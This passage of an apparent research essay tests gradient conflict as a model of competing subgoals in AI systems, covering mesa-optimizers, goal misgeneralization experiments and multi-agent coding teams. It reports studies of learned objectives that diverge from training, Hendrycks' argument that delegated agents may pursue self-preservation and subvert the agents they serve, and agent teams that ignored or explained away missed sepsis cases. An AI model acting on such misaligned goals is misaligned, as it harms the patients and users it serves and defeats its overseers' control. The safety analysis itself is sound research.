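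### What would a measure of gradient conflict register?

In the two-feature classifier, it would detect no conflict. Every example has the gradient (−3e, −e), so the gradients of any two batches have a cosine of 1 throughout training. Splitting the gradient by feature gives (−3e, 0) and (0, −e), which are always at right angles.

The competition appears in the curvature instead. The gradient for w₂ changes with w₁ at a rate of 3e(1 − e), which is 0.75 at the start, so raising w₁ by 0.1 shrinks the gradient for w₂ from 0.5 to about 0.43. But the error also shrinks in this way when a network has learned everything it needs, so we can't tell even from this measure whether the neglected feature will matter on new data.

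In the grokking experiments, one could compare the gradients of the prediction loss and the weight decay penalty. As with any weighted sum of two losses, the gradients cancel where training converges, so their cosine would be −1 whether the network has memorized its examples or learned the rule.

A conflict measure might detect competition between the context and memory strategies if a researcher first separated the data by strategy. Singh and colleagues built one set of inputs that only the context strategy can solve and another that only the memory strategy can. They did not compare the gradients from the two sets, but their results suggest that the gradients would tend to conflict in the first layer and agree for a time in the second. A single cosine similarity for the whole network could hide both effects.

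Under a single loss, conflict measures detect opposition between examples. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much the changes in loss on different tokens cancel out. If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 2 on another, the net change is 1 out of a possible 5, so the cancellation is 0.8. In language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters, progress slowed abruptly early in training. Cancellation rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown, enough to cut progress tenfold, while the changes on individual tokens shrank by only a third. Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to opposed gradients. But these gradients come from different tokens, and could oppose each other just as strongly in a network with no distinct parts.

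## How well does gradient conflict model competition between subgoals?

Measures of gradient conflict compare losses, tasks or examples, whereas the safety problem they might help to model involves parts of a system with different aims. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this problem subsystem alignment, which means building one unified agent whose parts don't work against each other or the agent as a whole. For example, an agent that aims to save the world might create a sub-agent that aims only to make money. The sub-agent might then suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money.

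### Why parts end up with different aims

In an essay for MIRI, the same two researchers give three reasons why a system might contain such parts: subgoals, pointers and search. Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. But if a system that builds houses has a part that cares only about stairs, that part can spoil the house. It should care about stairs only in the context of houses. To do that, it would have to understand houses well enough to build them itself, so dividing the work would save little.

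A pointer is a simplified version of the main goal, such as a score, that a subsystem receives in place of the goal itself. The subsystem can then raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The difficulty is getting the subsystem to do its task rather than just appear to the rest of the system to be doing it.

Search matters because designers can't write every part by hand. Training searches a huge range of possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds might itself pursue an aim. That aim must have correlated with high scores during training, but it need not be the one the designers intended.

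Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyze this possibility in detail. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does no such search. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, its learned objective may differ from the training loss. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

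They also warn that such an optimizer is usually the whole network, not a subagent inside it. In that case, the mismatch is between the network's aim and the loss that trained it, not between two heads whose gradients update the same parameters in conflicting directions.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that when AI agents delegate work to other agents, breaking a goal into pieces can distort it, and the delegated agents may have aims of their own, such as self-preservation, that lead them to subvert the agent they serve. One of the paper's examples is that in 2010 one US government department ran a campaign to make people eat more cheese while another agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. Another is gut bacteria, which help people digest food but can multiply and cause illness when antibiotics kill their competitors. Internal conflict is common,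 but government departments employ people with careers and bacteria reproduce, so these cases are better evidence about autonomous agents than about a router or an auxiliary head.

### Must subgoals compete?

In a LessWrong comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the argument. Shah thought it assumed that parts have long-term goals. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or with only familiar strategies. Shah gave the example of trying to write a good post, which doesn't lead Shah to check every word forever.

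Neither Demski nor Garrabrant answered Shah in that discussion, but Garrabrant told another commenter that designers would probably give a belief-forming part a limited goal, such as making its map of the world better than any slightly altered map. On a small scale, pursuing that goal looks the same as pursuing the unlimited goal of a perfect map, so a search for a part that does the first could find one that does the second. But Garrabrant called this scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was more likely to go wrong in some random direction.

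*Partial Agency*, an essay on short-sighted agents, raises a similar concern that an optimizer arising in training could give short-sighted answers on all the training data while having longer-term values. Shah's limits would then hold in training without being part of the optimizer's aim.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that designers can also limit what a part can affect. He argued that if a part's only output is a choice of items to show a user, even a superhuman replacement could do little damage. David Manheim replied that the basic difficulty remains, because designers can't give the part the full goal, however clever or simple the part is. Both points can be true, since a narrow output limits the damage but the part may still choose the wrong items.

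Auxiliary objectives offer some support for Shah's position. In the one-parameter example, a time limit turned a harmful auxiliary loss into a useful one. But gating could set that limit only by checking the primary gradient at every step. The hard part is to find an equivalent check when nobody can calculate the gradients.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works best when engineers give parts separate losses over shared parameters. An auxiliary loss with a constant weight is much like a part whose only goal concerns stairs, since nothing in it refers to the primary objective. The inner product of the gradients measures how strongly the two objectives conflict, at least for the next small step, whereas the arguments about stairs and money are qualitative.

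Loss weights also make precise what Demski and Garrabrant call robustness to relative scale. A design has this property if it keeps working when one part becomes much more powerful than another. A weighted sum lacks it, since a conflicting auxiliary gradient raises the primary loss once its weight is large enough. One-sided projection has the property for very small steps, but not for steps of a fixed size.

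Too much strength can also be a problem. The essay for MIRI mentions generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. If one becomes too strong, the other no longer gets a useful training signal. Similarly, a weak feature gets little training signal when a strong one has already removed most of the error.

Gradient conflict also models the isolation of subgoals, including its drawbacks. In the robot experiments, a stop-gradient sometimes prevented harm and sometimes deprived the shared network of useful training. The stairs problem is measurable in the image classifier with isolated modules, where early modules did well on their own goal in ways that hurt later ones. InfoPro reduced the harm by giving each module a local goal roughly tied to the main one.

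Engineers wrote down the objectives for all these parts. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish such intentional subsystems from those that arise by accident, and suggest that the intentional ones may be fairly easy to align if designers know how to delegate goals robustly. The record of auxiliary losses is a little less encouraging, because engineers often made the primary result worse even though they chose every loss and weight and could calculate every gradient.

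### Where there is no second gradient

A learned objective has no loss of its own. If an agent is rewarded for reaching doors but learns to reach red things, its only gradient comes from the door reward, and no training step is designed to make it reach more red things. A researcher could write a second loss for reaching red things and compare the two gradients, but would first have to guess that the agent had learned this objective.

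Even the right guess would give limited information, because the harm can begin once training ends and there are no more updates to compare. The parameters are then fixed, and as Hubinger and colleagues point out, an optimizer's actions depend on its learned objective and no longer on the training loss.

The objectives of two parts of a system can also agree during training but conflict once the system acts. Manheim gives the example of a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them. A part that sought only accurate beliefs would have a reason to hit someone to find out. If that part had learned to predict outcomes from recorded drives, its loss could have agreed perfectly with the loss for safe driving, since better predictions help the car avoid accidents. The conflict would begin only when the part could influence where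 the car went.

Similarly, two networks trained separately to run the two food campaigns would share no parameters, so their gradients could not conflict, but their advertisements would still work against each other. Detecting that conflict requires measuring how both networks' actions affect the same people.

### Two aims that agree on all the training data

The comparison fails most clearly when a wrong aim fits every training example. A model with two weights shows how this happens:

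output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The correct output is x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ in all the training data. If the loss is half the squared error, each weight's gradient is the error times its input. The error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x₁, so both gradients are

(w₁ + w₂ − 1) x₁²

Both weights start at 0 and receive identical updates. With a step size of 0.1 and an average x₁² of 1, each rises by 0.1 on the first step, and after 20 steps their sum is 0.99. They settle at 0.5 each, with a training loss of zero. If x₂ then becomes −x₁, the output is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = 0.

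The gradients from any two batches had a cosine of 1 until they vanished, so no conflict appeared during training. If a researcher suspected that the model was tracking x₂ and wrote a loss for that aim, this loss would equal the primary loss on the training data, and their gradients would be identical. On the new data, with both weights at 0.5, the gradients are proportional to (−1, 1) for the primary loss and (1, −1) for the suspected aim. Their cosine is −1, so the measure detects the conflict, but only on data that training never included.

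Including such data fixes the model, because if x₂ = −x₁ in even 1% of the training examples, the loss is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But progress toward this solution is slow, since the error in w₁ − w₂ takes about 350 steps to halve, compared with about 3 for the error in w₁ + w₂. Even with this data, the average gradients of the ordinary and the unusual examples are always at right angles, so projection would have nothing to remove.

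Without such examples, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data, and the result depends on details that the training loss doesn't reveal:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output when x₂ changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, but with x₂ three times as large as x₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8x₁ |
| First on examples where only x₂ predicts the answer | 0 | 1 | −x₁ |
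| First on examples where only x₁ predicts the answer | 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| With 1% of examples where x₂ = −x₁ | 1 | 0 | x₁ |

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, call this kind of ambiguity unidentifiability. They argue that when many objectives fit the training data equally well, most optimizers that score well will have a wrong one, because there are more wrong ones. The two-weight model supports their premise, since infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data. But it doesn't support their inference from the number of wrong objectives, because training doesn't pick among the pairs at random. The starting point, the size of the inputs and the order of training determine which pair it reaches.

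They also describe a case where training still fails to single out the right goal even though the data identify it. A button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the lamp matters, not the button. But training selects agents by their behavior, and an agent that aims to press the button behaves exactly like one that aims to light the lamp.

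### Learned goals in new situations

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiments. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end. In another test, agents learned to go to the corner of a maze where the cheese had always been.

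A third experiment involved an actual subgoal. Agents collected keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key always served the main goal, and nothing taught the agents when to stop. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys, though they could use only half. This is close to pursuing a subgoal without regard for the main goal.

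*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates how training produces such goals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a small maze. Twelve agents trained on only one goal object, and the other 96 went on to train on a second. Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

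These 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents also kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the shared feature more and the new one less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with gradient starvation.

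The two-weight model reproduces the main effects. A larger input gets most of the credit, as a salient shape does. A weight learned in an earlier stage persists and already removes the error, so the other weight doesn't change. In the second stage, the first goal no longer has a reward or a gradient, but it persists because the new reward doesn't penalize it.

Brown and Young could also predict the agents' preferences from their training history. Their method simulates how training on each reward would change a few numbers that describe what an agent values. It fitted the observed choices well and generalized to kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. For agents like these, the order and content of training may therefore be a more useful guide to learned goals than comparing gradients at any one moment. But consistent choices don't prove that the agents were optimizers in Hubinger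 and colleagues' sense, because a network that simply steers toward crosses would behave the same way without searching over plans.

Language models can contain competing strategies too. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a 1-billion-parameter model two strategies by training it on answers from two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused to answer those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model learned to respond as each character about half of the time.

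They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labeled A. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed which strategy the model used, and the model probably still had the ability to answer B questions.

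They also analyzed an idealized mixture in which training changes only how often the model uses each fixed strategy. Strategies that earn less than the maximum reward die out, and among those that earn the maximum, the most common one grows relative to the others. For example, suppose two strategies earn the maximum reward and start with shares of 40% and 20%, while a third earns nothing and starts with 40%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the first two have about 88% and 11%. Early luck can therefore determine which of two equally rewarded strategies a model uses, and the two may behave very differently in other situations.

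A researcher with both A and B questions could have detected the competition between Alice and Bob. In the idealized two-strategy mixture, raising one share lowers the other by the same amount, so the gradients for A and B questions point in opposite directions. But a researcher who trains only on A questions never computes the gradient for B questions. As with x₁ and x₂, measuring gradient conflict can reveal the problem only if the researcher already has the right data.

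### Teams that fall short without opposed goals

The parts of a system can undermine a goal they all share. Hendrycks argues this using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighborhoods become highly segregated although every resident wants some diversity. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by comparing a single AI agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. No agent had a hostile role or a goal that conflicted with the others'.

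In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, the fewest that meets the 95% goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient.

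The teams chose a compromise that missed more cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models. The teams did better on the cost goal, since treating fewer patients saves money. Their result counts as a failure only if the single agent's compromise was better, which is a reasonable assumption when a missed case is fatal.

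Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team tended to stay within their assigned modules, so often nobody tested the complete program on patient data. Agents that did notice missed cases were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else. The gap averaged 24 points across the models. It shrank to 18 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, to 17 after they also adjusted for whether any had discovered the harm, and to 4 after they adjusted for whether any had tried to fix it.

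This adjustment does not prove causation, because runs in which an agent tried to fix the program may have differed in other ways. Another language model also judged the agents' behavior from their transcripts. The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. However, testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

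Gradient conflict can't be measured here, because all nine agents used the same fixed parameters and no training took place during the task. The remedies it suggests wouldn't have helped either. The agents had no separate losses to reweight, and more isolation would probably have made matters worse, since the programmers already couldn't message each other.

The results also complicate Shah's case for limited subgoals. A programmer that works only on its own module has such a subgoal, which keeps it from overreaching. But when every agent respects its limits, a problem that belongs to no module can go unfixed. Srinivasan and colleagues got the most reliable improvement by making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, letting it change any file, and having the manager write a shared safety document. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety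 didn't reliably close the gap.
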